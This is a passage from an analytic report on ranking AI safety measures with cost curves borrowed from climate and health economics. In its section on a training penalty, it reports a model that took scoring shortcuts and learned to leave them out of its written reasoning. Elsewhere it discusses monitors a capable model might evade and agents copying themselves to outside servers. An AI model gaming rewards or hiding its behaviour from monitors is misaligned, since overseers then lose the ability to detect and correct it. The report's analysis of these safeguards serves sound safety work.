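SaferAI suggests that defenders could use these models to find the bottlenecks in an attack and concentrate their resources there. In the nine scenarios, AI tended to help attackers most with getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage, though the pattern varied a lot. Knowing where AI helps attackers isn't enough to rank defences, however, because companies may be able to do little about a step that AI makes much easier.

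Murray and colleagues did not model how defenders would respond. They also assumed that attackers had full access to the AI, because people were still finding ways around even the best developers' safeguards. Their results therefore contain no value of *f* for any safety measure. They recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the numbers could help people prioritize risks.

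Murray and colleagues suggest accounting for a safeguard by multiplying the harm that AI adds by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI. Suppose a type of attack would cause $200 million of damage a year without AI and $320 million with it. A safeguard that keeps half of the attackers from using the AI reduces the damage to $260 million. This removes half of the harm that AI adds but only 19 percent of the total, so the analyst has to state which baseline they are using. The analyst also needs evidence that the safeguard stops half of the attackers. Tests of attack success rates could help, if the testers try as hard as real criminals would.

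The models leave out some links between their variables, such as the effect of an attack's chance of success on how many criminals attempt it. A defence that makes attacks fail more often might also deter some criminals, in which case the models would underestimate how much risk it removes. Murray and colleagues also think their method probably understates the risk from rare, extremely damaging attacks, which matter most to anyone ranking measures against catastrophe. The nine scenarios don't add up to the total risk from AI-assisted hacking, because the team had to define each one narrowly enough to estimate.

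Analysts can check their estimates for common cyberattacks against yearly damage figures. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage by ten and the figures barely change, something in the model is probably wrong. One SaferAI model predicts a large rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can do all the BountyBench tasks, and security firms should be able to see such a rise. But it would be hard to know how much of it came from AI, since AI models, criminals and defences are all changing at once. SaferAI thinks the same procedure could work for biological weapons and for loss of control over AI, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

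### Asking experts which measures work

Analysts can also skip the model and ask experts to rate the measures. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts, in fields from AI safety to critical infrastructure, about 27 measures. The experts considered many of them effective and technically feasible. Three did best:

- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information
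- having outsiders audit a model before its release
- assessing the risks before release

More than 60 percent of the experts agreed on these measures in all four risk areas, and more than 40 percent included them in their preferred combination.

The share of experts who think a measure works does not measure how much risk it removes. Suppose 90 out of 100 experts think one measure would remove 2 percent of a risk, and the other ten think it would remove none. For a second measure, 40 experts expect it to remove 20 percent of the risk and 60 expect it to remove none. Far more experts think the first measure works, but their average estimate of the risk removed is 1.8 percent for the first and 8 percent for the second.

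The three favourite measures also work mainly by producing information, which helps only if developers act on it. Experts who rate audits highly may be assuming that developers will act on the findings, but a survey can't reveal this assumption unless it includes a question about it.

Counting recommendations is even easier. Of the 831 measures that Saeri and colleagues collected from 13 frameworks, 127 were about testing and auditing, 125 about risk management and 50 about monitoring after release. Testing might appear often because it works, or because it is familiar and easy to write into a policy. The later Delphi study, summarised in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had experts rate risks rather than individual measures.

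*The 2025 Peregrine Report* (2025) collects 208 proposals from interviews with 48 experts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, government AI institutes and elsewhere. Interviewers asked what they would do over the next two years if they had unlimited money and could hire anyone. The proposals cover eight areas, from alignment research to crisis preparation, and the organisers gave the report to several large funders to help them plan. Assuming an unlimited budget is a good way to get ideas, but it gives the experts no reason to rank them by cost-effectiveness. A funder could use the proposals as possible blocks for a cost curve, but would still have to estimate how much risk each one removes (the block's width) and the cost per unit of risk removed (its height).

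Experts may also have different dangers in mind. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but more than an outsider might expect disputed this or other standard views. Someone who worries about takeover and someone who worries about terrorism could rate an output filter very differently even if they agree completely about what it does.

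A survey for a cost curve would have to name the catastrophe, the period and the exact version of the measure. For example, it could ask by what fraction requiring every large developer to pass an outside audit before releasing a model would reduce the chance of an AI-assisted attack killing a million people in the next five years. Experts could give a range as well as a best guess, as they did for SaferAI. They already know enough to give rough answers, and the width of their ranges would show how uncertain they are. It would also help to record each expert's field. If interpretability research ranks near the top only among interpretability researchers, the result probably reflects who answered the survey.

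### Dividing up a field's total effect

Donors often want a simpler number, the cost of averting one unit of catastrophe risk. The forum post on microdooms comes close, estimating 10 to 286 microdooms averted per career, depending on the total it assumes for the whole workforce. Two hypothetical workforces would give the same figures. This example assumes that each career costs a donor $5 million.

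| Assumption | Microdooms averted per career | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people remove 1 point | 10 | $5 billion |
| 350 people remove 10 points | 286 | $175 million |

Most of the difference comes from the assumed total risk reduction, which is ten times larger in the second row, while the workforces differ by less than a factor of three. Donors can count the people in a field fairly easily, but nobody knows whether those people will remove one percentage point of risk or ten. Both rows look cheap at the post's price of $40 million per microdoom, or $400 billion per point, so a donor might feel reassured by a result that depends mostly on a guess about the total.

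The average is also the wrong figure for deciding whether to fund one more person. If 1,000 people remove 1 percentage point of risk and 2,000 would remove 1.2, the second thousand add 0.2 points, or 2 microdooms each. A donor who used the first thousand's average of 10 microdooms would expect five times too much from each new recruit.

A figure for the whole field also can't rank the measures within it, because it gives interpretability, auditing and security research the same value per person. To rank them, the donor would have to divide the assumed total among the measures, which requires estimating *f* for each one.

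### A budget for the whole problem

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) models how large the total budget should be. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's economic output per person in the United States. In the model, a society gives up some present consumption to lower the chance of catastrophe, and keeps spending until another dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. For most of the parameter values Jones tried, the best amount to spend was at least 1 percent of national output a year, even with no weight on future generations.

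For a country of 340 million people, removing one percentage point of the risk of everyone's death is worth $34 trillion at $10 million per life. This may be a good argument for spending more on safety, but it isn't enough to decide which programmes to fund. If one programme costs $50 billion per point and another costs $5 trillion, both cost far less than $34 trillion. Yet spending $100 billion would remove 2 points through the first programme and 0.02 through the second.

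Jones's model also requires an estimate of how far the risk falls as spending rises. Someone with a reliable cost curve could find this by adding up the blocks from left to right. Without one, Jones had to assume the relationship and test how different assumptions changed the answer. The optimal budget therefore depends on the same missing estimates as the ranking.

### A penalty that hid the behaviour

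Developers can measure some effects directly by comparing a model's behaviour with and without a safety measure. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes an accident that shows how this can go wrong. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for problems. In one training run, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts to score well without properly doing the task, but mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too.

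Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Training had taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, so the 61 percent fall overstated any fall in shortcut-taking. If Google had counted only the openly discussed shortcuts, it might have concluded that the penalty had an *f* of 0.61.

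The penalty may even have increased the risk, because anyone who relies on reading the model's reasoning would now miss more of its shortcuts than before, including any that matter more than a test score. On a cost curve, though, the penalty would have appeared to remove a lot of risk at low cost.

Unlike insulation, a model in training can learn to satisfy whatever the developer measures, so an analyst should judge a safety measure by evidence that played no part in the training. For example, the developer could check for shortcuts by having people inspect the finished work without looking at the reasoning. If their findings differ greatly from the measurement used in training, the estimate of *f* isn't ready to go on a chart. Google gives this episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

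### Low risk and limited ability

Even a correct estimate of the remaining risk may not show how much the safety measures reduced it. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

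A model that can't cause a catastrophe poses little risk with or without Anthropic's safety measures, so it would be a mistake to credit those measures for all the risk that didn't materialise. Climate analysts have a similar problem when a recession cuts emissions just after a government introduces a carbon tax.

For the same reason, a safeguard can look less useful than it will be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model tries to cause a catastrophe and a 1 percent chance that it could succeed if nobody stopped it. Suppose also that monitoring would catch half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

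| Chance that the model is able | Risk without monitoring | Risk with monitoring | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5 |

Monitoring removes half of the risk in both rows, but it removes 50 times as many percentage points from the more capable model. If monitoring costs the same for both models, its cost per point is 50 times lower for the more capable one. These figures depend on monitoring still catching half of the attempts, and a more capable model might be better at avoiding detection. The analyst should therefore state which generation of models an estimate covers and update it when a more capable generation arrives.

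Under controlled conditions, a developer can partly test how much risk monitoring removes by having a model attempt a task the monitoring is meant to stop. The model's failure is evidence that the monitoring works only if the model can do the task with the monitoring switched off. If it fails then too, the test shows only that the model lacks the ability.

### Six weeks of delay, or three days

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in an essay that the company wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining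 Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research, so it can presumably use the six weeks to develop better methods for the next model and make up most of the lost time.

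Amodei also announced that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and he proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures model to estimate how much such rules would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

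| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
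| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

The 14-day wait does much better than the six-week pretraining delay, mainly because Lifland assumes Anthropic will repeat the wait for every model while AI is speeding up its own development, whereas the delay happens once. The two sets of estimates broadly agree, but this is weak confirmation because they come from the same model. If that model's estimate of how much AI speeds up research is wrong, all five rows could be wrong.

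Amodei compared six weeks with the gap between competitors, while Lifland measured the effect on when dangerous AI arrives, so they may agree about what will happen. Neither figure is an amount of risk. To put the delay on a cost curve, someone would have to estimate how much each extra day of preparation reduces risk.

Suppose an extra year would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. Two and a half days would then reduce it by about 0.03 points. But the forecast leaves out any benefit from improving security and alignment, which was Anthropic's stated purpose. If better security cut the chance of a catastrophic theft from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, it would remove another 0.1 points, more than three times the effect of the delay. An analyst who counted only the 2 to 3 days of delay would then miss most of the reduction in risk.

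Days of delay are more useful for comparing measures whose main purpose is to slow AI down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, considered a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They thought it would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down. They worried, among other things, that developers could get around it, because a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

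## Putting the measures in order

Once each measure has a cost and an estimated effect, the analyst can divide the cost by the effect and sort the results. This works well for a donor with a fixed budget if every measure costs money, but the ranking is unreliable for measures that save money. Estimates for AI are also so rough that even a sound method gives an order that depends a good deal on chance.

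### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a donor has $10 million and three measures to choose from. None of them affects what the others achieve, and half the money buys half the effect.

| Measure | Full cost | Risk removed | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security grants | $6 million | 12 units | $0.50 million |
| Outside testing | $5 million | 9 units | $0.56 million |
| Interpretability research | $5 million | 8.5 units | $0.59 million |

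Working down the list, the donor pays for all of the security grants and four-fifths of the testing, which removes 19.2 units. No other split of the money removes more. Moving $1 million from security to interpretability, for example, gives up 2 units and gains 1.7. If a plan funds a more expensive measure while a cheaper one is still available, shifting a dollar to the cheaper one removes more risk.

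Health services use lists like this to decide which treatments to offer. *Setting priorities for the health care sector in Zimbabwe* describes buying the treatment with the lowest ratio first, then the next, until the budget runs out. It assumes that a health service can buy part of any treatment and that returns are constant.

If the donor can't buy part of a measure, the list can fail badly. The security grants have the best ratio, so the donor buys them first. They remove 12 units and leave $4 million, which isn't enough for either of the other measures. The best plan is to skip the security grants and buy the other two, which costs exactly $10 million and removes 17.5 units.

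The loss from following the list is always smaller than the effect of the first measure that doesn't fit. Here the loss is 5.5 units, less than the 9 that testing would have removed. A foundation making 200 small grants can therefore use the list safely. A government choosing among a few large programmes should compare whole combinations instead. A computer can check all 1,024 combinations of ten measures almost instantly.

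In *Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints*, Dakin and Tsiachristas (2024) compared the two approaches for a health service with £1.4 billion, 128,000 hours of operating theatre time and 23 treatments to choose from, most of them hypothetical. They measured health in quality-adjusted life-years, each equal to a year in full health.

| | Ratio list | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments all or nothing | 732,243 | 739,332 |
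| Partial adoption allowed | 741,228 | 742,329 |

The list did about 1 percent worse when treatments were all or nothing, and 0.15 percent worse when they could be partly adopted. Some of the loss came from the limit on theatre time, which an ordinary cost ratio ignores. One remedy is to count the scarce resource at more than its price. Here, counting each £1 of theatre time as £5.36 led to the best plan when partial adoption was possible. Spending leftover money on more theatre time did better still, at 743,320.

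An AI developer's scarce resource may be people who can build safeguards. If so, training more of them may belong on the list.

### Why the ratio fails below zero

Taylor showed that the ratio stops working when a measure saves money. One of his examples compares the same insulation in a gas-heated home and an electrically heated one. To isolate the effect of carbon, he assumed that both fuels cost the same.

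| | Gas-heated home | Electrically heated home |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost per megawatt-hour saved | −£15.41 | −£15.41 |
| Carbon avoided per megawatt-hour | 51.8 kg | 124.1 kg |
| Net cost per tonne of carbon | −£297 | −£124 |
| Rank by ratio among 14 measures | 5th | 9th |

Insulating the electric home saves the same amount of money and avoids more than twice the carbon, yet it ranks four places lower. Avoiding more carbon lowers the cost per tonne of a measure that costs money, but it also lowers the apparent saving per tonne of a measure that saves money. If a home's heating were so clean that insulation avoided only 1 kilogram of carbon per megawatt-hour, insulating it would have a ratio of −£15,410 per tonne and would top the list.

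Taylor then asked whether any other score could do better. Let *c* be the net cost and *g* the emissions avoided, both per unit of energy saved, and let a lower score *M* be better. He set two requirements:

1. *M* should fall when the cost falls and when the emissions avoided rise.
2. Nobody should have grounds to prefer one of two measures with the same score.

Multiplying *c* by *g* meets requirement 1 for measures that save money but fails requirement 2. A measure that saves £50 and avoids 1 kilogram would tie with one that saves £1 and avoids 50 kilograms, although an investor would prefer the first and an environmentalist the second.

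To rule out such disputes, Taylor argues, tied measures must have the same ratio of cost to emissions. The score must therefore depend only on that ratio, so *M* = *f*(*c*/*g*). Its rates of change are

∂*M*/∂*c* = *f*′ ÷ *g*

∂*M*/∂*g* = −*f*′ × *c* ÷ *g*²

Since *g* is positive, *M* falls with cost only if *f*′ is positive. The second line then has the opposite sign to *c*. Avoiding more emissions therefore lowers the score when *c* is positive, as it should, but raises it when *c* is negative, which breaks requirement 1. So for measures that save money, no score can meet both requirements.

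The algebra is correct, but much depends on requirement 2, which rules out any agreed exchange rate between money and carbon. Taylor argues that it makes sense to ask the price of avoiding emissions when someone gives up money to do it, but that a measure with a negative cost involves no exchange because it saves money as well as avoiding emissions.

Real curves contain this error, though it is often small. When Taylor used another method to rank the measures in the study that supplied his data, only three changed position. Electricity cost about four times as much as gas, so measures that avoided more carbon usually saved more money too. But in a McKinsey curve for Britain, improvements to the structure of buildings ranked just ahead of lighting, although by Taylor's estimate lighting saved more money and avoided more emissions per unit of energy.

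Levihn describes a more serious case in *On the problem of optimizing through least cost per unit*. A published study had concluded that cutting emissions was more efficient in Sweden, where energy is already low in carbon, than in Poland. Levihn says correcting the ranking would reverse this conclusion.

### Three other ways to rank

If measures that save money are independent and there are enough staff and capital for all of them, all are worth doing and they don't need to be ranked. The order matters when measures compete for the same engineers or upfront money, or when one would replace another. All four options in Levihn's example save money. The last column adds a value of 2 for each unit of emissions avoided.

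| Option | Net cost | Emissions avoided | Order by ratio | Taylor's tiers | Levihn's least cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 5 | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd equal | 3rd (20) |
| B | −15 | 10 | 4th | 1st | 2nd | 1st (35) |
| C | −10 | 1 | 1st | 3rd | 3rd equal | 4th (12) |
| D | −17 | 8 | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 2nd (33) |

The ratio puts C first, although every other option avoids more emissions and saves at least as much money.

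Taylor's remedy is Pareto ranking. One measure dominates another if it is at least as good on both money and emissions and better on at least one. The analyst puts every measure that nothing dominates in the top tier, removes those measures, and repeats the process with the rest. B and D share the top tier because D saves more money and B avoids more emissions. In the insulation example, the electric home moves ahead of the gas home.

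The tiers don't require a carbon price, but they can't rank B against D. If most measures involve some trade-off between money and emissions, nearly all of them may end up in one tier. The method is also hard to combine with an ordinary curve, because a small increase can push a measure's cost above zero, where the analyst ranks it differently.

Levihn's main objection is that tiers fail when options depend on one another. Meier recalculated the remaining improvements to a house after choosing each one. With this method, if B and D are tied, the analyst doesn't know which to install first and which to recalculate, and installing one might make the other pointless.

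Levihn would rank options by net cost alone, lowest first, and check that together they avoid enough emissions. This suits a company that mainly wants to make money and has a target to meet, and it gives an order in which to recalculate. But it ranks A and C equally, though A avoids five times the emissions. Levihn accepts that someone with a different goal would need a different measure of success.

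Ward (2014), in *The failure of marginal abatement cost curves in optimising a transition*, also calls the ratio "entirely inappropriate" for measures with negative costs. According to Levihn, Ward proposes putting a value on avoided emissions. The analyst can then calculate

net benefit = value per unit × units avoided − net cost

If a unit is worth 2, B scores 10 × 2 + 15 = 35 and D scores 8 × 2 + 17 = 33. B comes first whenever a unit is worth more than 1, and D comes first when it is worth less.

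Taylor had already considered a score of this kind and rejected it because it needs a carbon price, which may be volatile, and he thought investors and environmentalists were unlikely to agree on one. That objection is weaker for a government that already has an official carbon value. It also matters less when every plausible price gives the same ranking, since people then don't need to agree on the price.

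Health economists have the same problem with treatments that save money. Abbott, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Economic evaluation*, warn that a negative ratio can mislead, because it can also describe a treatment that costs more and makes patients worse. Net benefit distinguishes the two cases, and *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* points out that net benefit still orders options correctly when an effect is zero or changes sign.

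Net benefit is less useful for dividing a fixed budget, because it favours big measures. If a unit is worth $1 million, a $10 million programme that removes 15 units has a net benefit of $5 million, while a $1 million grant that removes 4 has a net benefit of $3 million. But ten such grants, if available, would remove 40 units for the same $10 million. A donor should therefore use the ratio for measures that cost money and net benefit for those that save it.

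### Two safeguards that save a developer money

In an invented example, an AI developer has engineers for only one of two safeguards. A filter that blocks abusive customers would save $2 million a year after all costs and remove one unit of risk. A monitor that stops the developer's AI agents from damaging files and systems would save the same amount but remove four units. The example assumes that these savings are real.

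| | Net cost | Risk removed | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | −$2 million | 1 unit | −$2 million |
| Monitor | −$2 million | 4 units | −$0.5 million |

On a cost curve, the filter ranks ahead of the monitor, although the monitor saves the same amount of money and removes four times the risk. A product improvement that saved $2 million and removed only a hundredth of a unit of risk would rank ahead of both, at −$200 million per unit. The left end of an AI cost curve could therefore fill up with measures that are good for business but do almost nothing for safety, which would appear as deep, narrow blocks below the axis.

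Tiers and net benefit both put the monitor first. If it saved only $1 million, the two safeguards would share a tier, and the developer would need to put a value *V* on a unit of risk. The monitor comes first if

4*V* + $1 million > *V* + $2 million

which means that a unit must be worth more than about $333,000. The developer doesn't need an exact value, only to know which side of that figure it is on.

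A harmful measure could also appear at the left of the chart. If a training penalty costs $1 million and adds one unit of risk by teaching a model to hide its behaviour, its ratio is −$1 million per unit, the same as for a measure that saves $1 million and removes one unit. The analyst should check the signs of both the cost and the effect before dividing. It is safest to list measures with negative costs in a separate table, with money and risk in different columns.

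### How often the better-looking measure is better

Even when every cost is positive, the ranking is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. Piseddu and Vanhuyse note in *Cost efficiency of municipal green bonds' measures* that climate curves suffer from "penny switching", where a slight change in an input substantially alters the results. Estimates for AI safety measures are much less certain than forecasts of fuel prices.

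Suppose the best cost estimate is $2 million per unit of risk for a filter and $6 million for an audit. Each true cost has a 90 percent chance of lying between a tenth of its estimate and ten times its estimate. The errors are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), so an estimate is as likely to be too high by a factor of five as too low by the same factor.

On a bell curve, 90 percent of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. In base-10 logarithms, a factor of 100 is 2, so the standard deviation of each estimate is

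2 ÷ (2 × 1.645) = 0.608

The difference between two independent estimates has a larger standard deviation:

0.608 × √2 = 0.860

The medians differ by a factor of three, which is log(3) = 0.477 on a log scale, or 0.477 ÷ 0.860 = 0.555 standard deviations. About 71 percent of a bell curve lies below that point, so the filter has a 71 percent chance of being cheaper per unit than the audit.

| Gap between the medians | 90% ranges spanning a factor of 10 | 90% ranges spanning a factor of 100 |
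|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 76% | 64% |
| Threefold | 87% | 71% |
| Tenfold | 99% | 88% |

With the wider ranges, which span a factor of 100, the medians would have to differ about 26-fold for the analyst to be 95 percent sure of the order. A factor of 100 is not an extreme assumption for AI catastrophes, since the 90 percent interval for the yearly cost of cybercrime, which people can at least observe, already spans a factor of ten.

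Some errors, such as an error in the size of a risk that both measures reduce, affect both estimates equally and don't change their order. If shared errors account for three-quarters of the variance of each estimate, the chance that the filter is really better rises from 71 to 87 percent. The order of measures against one risk can therefore be more reliable than any of the individual estimates.

A donor who wants to remove the most risk on average should divide a programme's average cost by its average effect. Averaging the possible costs per unit instead makes programmes with uncertain effects look too expensive. Suppose a $9 million programme is equally likely to remove one unit of risk or nine. It removes five units on average, so it costs $1.8 million per unit. Averaging the two possible costs per unit, $9 million and $1 million, would give $5 million.

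### Why the top measure usually disappoints

A measure can reach the top of a list because it is good or because someone overestimated it. The more measures there are and the rougher the estimates, the more likely the top measure was greatly overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because the analyst picks the highest ones.

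If ten measures were equally cost-effective, and each estimate were as uncertain as those for the filter and the audit, the top-ranked measure would typically look almost nine times as cost-effective as it is. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 1.54 × 0.608 = 0.94 in base-10 logarithms. With 100 measures, the top one would look about 33 times as cost-effective as it is. Real measures do differ, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but the top measure in a long list of speculative proposals is still likely to be badly overestimated.

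The usual correction is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the analyst would have expected before seeing that estimate. Working in logarithms,

shrunk estimate = prior + *w* × (raw estimate − prior)

*w* = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values across measures, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. A precise estimate has a *w* close to 1 and hardly changes, but as σ grows, *w* falls toward 0 and the estimate moves toward the prior.

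Suppose a typical safety measure costs $10 million per unit of risk reduced, and 90 percent of measures cost between about $3 million and $32 million per unit. The analyst has a rough estimate for a new research idea and a more precise one for a safeguard that developers have tested.

| | Raw cost per unit | 90% range of error | *w* | Shrunk cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research idea | $0.2 million | Factor of 100 | 0.2 | $4.6 million |
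| Tested safeguard | $1 million | Factor of 10 | 0.5 | $3.2 million |

The research idea looked five times as cost-effective as the tested safeguard, but the safeguard now ranks higher. Both still look better than a typical measure, though by much less than in the raw figures.

Shrinking changes the order only because the two estimates differ in quality. Equally rough estimates with the same prior would keep their order, but the gaps between them would narrow. With a *w* of 0.2, the threefold gap between the filter and the audit would shrink to a factor of about 1.25. The 71 percent figure holds if the ranges already include everything the analyst knew. If they describe only the errors in the estimates, adding this prior lowers the filter's chance of being better to about 60 percent.

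An analyst can base the prior for home insulation on completed jobs like those in Illinois, but the prior for AI catastrophes has to come from judgement. If that prior is too pessimistic, it would push an exceptional measure too far down the list. A donor can reduce this danger by paying for a small test of a promising idea before deciding on a large grant, since a better estimate needs less shrinking. If the measures at the top of the list keep falling further short of their estimates than those lower down, the analyst is shrinking the estimates too little.

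## Measures that overlap, depend on each other or change behaviour

Ranking by ratio, Pareto tiers or net benefit assigns each measure a single effect, regardless of what else is in place. At the National Research Council workshop, Jaccard put this first among the problems with climate curves. A chart with separate blocks for efficient light bulbs and for better walls and roofs implies that neither affects the other. But old bulbs also warm the house, so replacing them makes the heating work harder, which cancels part of the saving. Kesicki and Ekins made the same criticism of curves built one measure at a time.

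Meier dealt with this by recalculating the remaining improvements after each choice. That works if the measure chosen first still belongs in the plan at the end, which isn't always true.

### Nine measures at a cement plant

Glenk, Meier and Reichelstein (2025), in *Constructing Carbon Abatement Cost Curves*, compared combinations of measures instead of treating each measure as a separate block on the curve. (This is Rebecca Meier, not the author of the 1982 thesis.) Their example is a typical European cement plant that emits 832,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Its owner can choose from nine measures, of which five change the fuel, ingredients or grinding and four capture carbon dioxide.

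Some of these measures affect each other. About two-thirds of the emissions come from the limestone, which releases carbon dioxide when heated. One measure is a new kiln that captures this gas. It has less to capture if the plant has already replaced some limestone with recycled concrete. Burning biomass instead of coal doesn't change how much the kiln captures, because the kiln doesn't capture emissions from fuel.

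Nine yes-or-no choices give up to 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Only 18 are cost-efficient, meaning that no other combination gets emissions as low for the same money or less. Across a wide range of carbon prices, only nine of those 18 are ever the best choice. Four of them show how the plan changes:

| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions left | What the plant does |
|---|---|---|
| €85 | 66% | Grinds more finely and uses biomass, recycled concrete and calcined clay |
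| €126 | 22% | Replaces the clay with carbonated fines (treated concrete dust) and adds the new kiln |
| €141 | 4% | Switches to calcium looping, which also captures emissions from fuel |
| €1,249 | 0.3% | Adds a second capture technology |

The best plan includes calcined clay at €85 but not at €126. The new kiln is worth having only between €126 and €141. Measures can't drop out like this on an ordinary cost curve, because a stricter target adds blocks on the right without removing any on the left.

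Amine scrubbing, one of the four capture technologies, is never part of the best plan. Yet Glenk and colleagues mention that the large producer Heidelberg Materials recently chose it for the first cement plant with industrial-scale carbon capture. Perhaps the alternatives were not ready, or the company's costs differed from the industry averages in the model.

The resulting curve doesn't rise steadily either. An example of a simpler plant, with invented numbers, shows why. Measure A avoids 10 tonnes for €100, and measure B avoids 20 tonnes for €600. The measures don't affect each other, but the plant can't adopt either one in part.

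| Plan | Tonnes avoided | Total cost | Extra cost per extra tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | €100 | €10 |
| B | 20 | €600 | €50 |
| A and B | 30 | €700 | €10 |

To go from cutting 10 tonnes to cutting 20, the plant drops A and buys B instead, which costs €500 more for the extra 10 tonnes. To cut 30, it buys A again. The marginal cost per tonne goes from €10 to €50 and back to €10. In the cement study, biomass fuel moves in and out of the plan in the same way, and several steps along the curve cost only about €5 a tonne.

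A carbon price would never lead the simpler plant to choose B alone, since any price high enough to justify B would also justify adding A for another €10 a tonne. A plant legally required to avoid exactly 20 tonnes would choose B. For the same reason, half of the 18 cost-efficient cement plans make sense under some emissions limit but not at any carbon price. An AI developer that faces a legal limit on risk might need a different set of safeguards from one that pays for risk through insurance or lawsuits.

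### Ranking packages

Glenk and colleagues took the cost and effect of each measure from an industry report and wrote formulas for how the measures combine inside a cement plant, which meant they did not have to estimate 512 combinations separately. AI developers have no such formulas, so their analysts need another way to handle interactions.

Marilyn Brown's policy supply curves avoid part of the problem. A builder can meet an energy code with better windows, thicker insulation or a mix of the two. If the analyst estimates the fuel used by the finished house, the code's block on the curve already accounts for any overlap between windows and insulation. Overlap between policies remains, because a subsidy for efficient boilers saves less fuel in houses that the code has already improved.

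Jaccard preferred curves derived from models that also track individual technologies, so that efficient bulbs are spread gradually along the curve instead of filling one block. *A marginal abatement cost curve for material efficiency accounting for uncertainty* (Dunant, Skelton and colleagues, 2019) kept the list of measures but accounted for several measures being used at once and for how they interact.

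Packages are most useful for measures that do nothing alone. A monitor that detects an AI agent copying itself to an outside server removes no risk without a response team to shut the agent down, and the team removes none unless it is alerted. Ranked separately, each has an infinite cost per unit of risk removed and can't be plotted on the chart, though the two together might be excellent value for money. An analyst should therefore check what else each measure needs in order to work, and put the missing part in the same block.

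### What two safeguards remove together

Suppose two safeguards work independently and each would halve a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The first one added lowers the risk to 5 percent, and the second lowers it to 2.5 percent. Whichever is added second looks half as effective, because it removes 2.5 percentage points instead of 5. If each safeguard costs $10 million, the cost per percentage point removed is $2 million for the first and $4 million for the second.

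Other relationships give other totals:

| How the safeguards relate | First alone | Second alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fail in the same cases | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| They fail independently | 5 points | 5 points | 7.5 points |
| Each stops exactly what the other misses | 5 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| Detection and response | 0 points | 0 points | 5 points |

Testing the safeguards one at a time gives the same results in each of the first three rows. In each case, a cost curve would show two blocks of 5 points that together remove the whole risk, which is right only if each safeguard stops exactly what the other misses.

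An analyst could divide the credit by averaging each safeguard's contribution over both orders, which gives 3.75 points each if the safeguards are independent. These shares add up to the correct total, but 3.75 is the wrong number for deciding whether to buy either safeguard, because the first one bought contributes 5 points and the second contributes 2.5.

### A unit that adds up

Independent safeguards can still go on an ordinary chart if the analyst changes the unit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It explains that if safeguards fail independently, an attack's chance of getting past all of them is the product of its chances of getting past each one.

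Let *r* be the starting risk and *f*<sub>i</sub> the fraction that safeguard *i* removes, so that it leaves 1 − *f*<sub>i</sub>. The remaining risk *R* is

*R* = *r* × (1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>) × …

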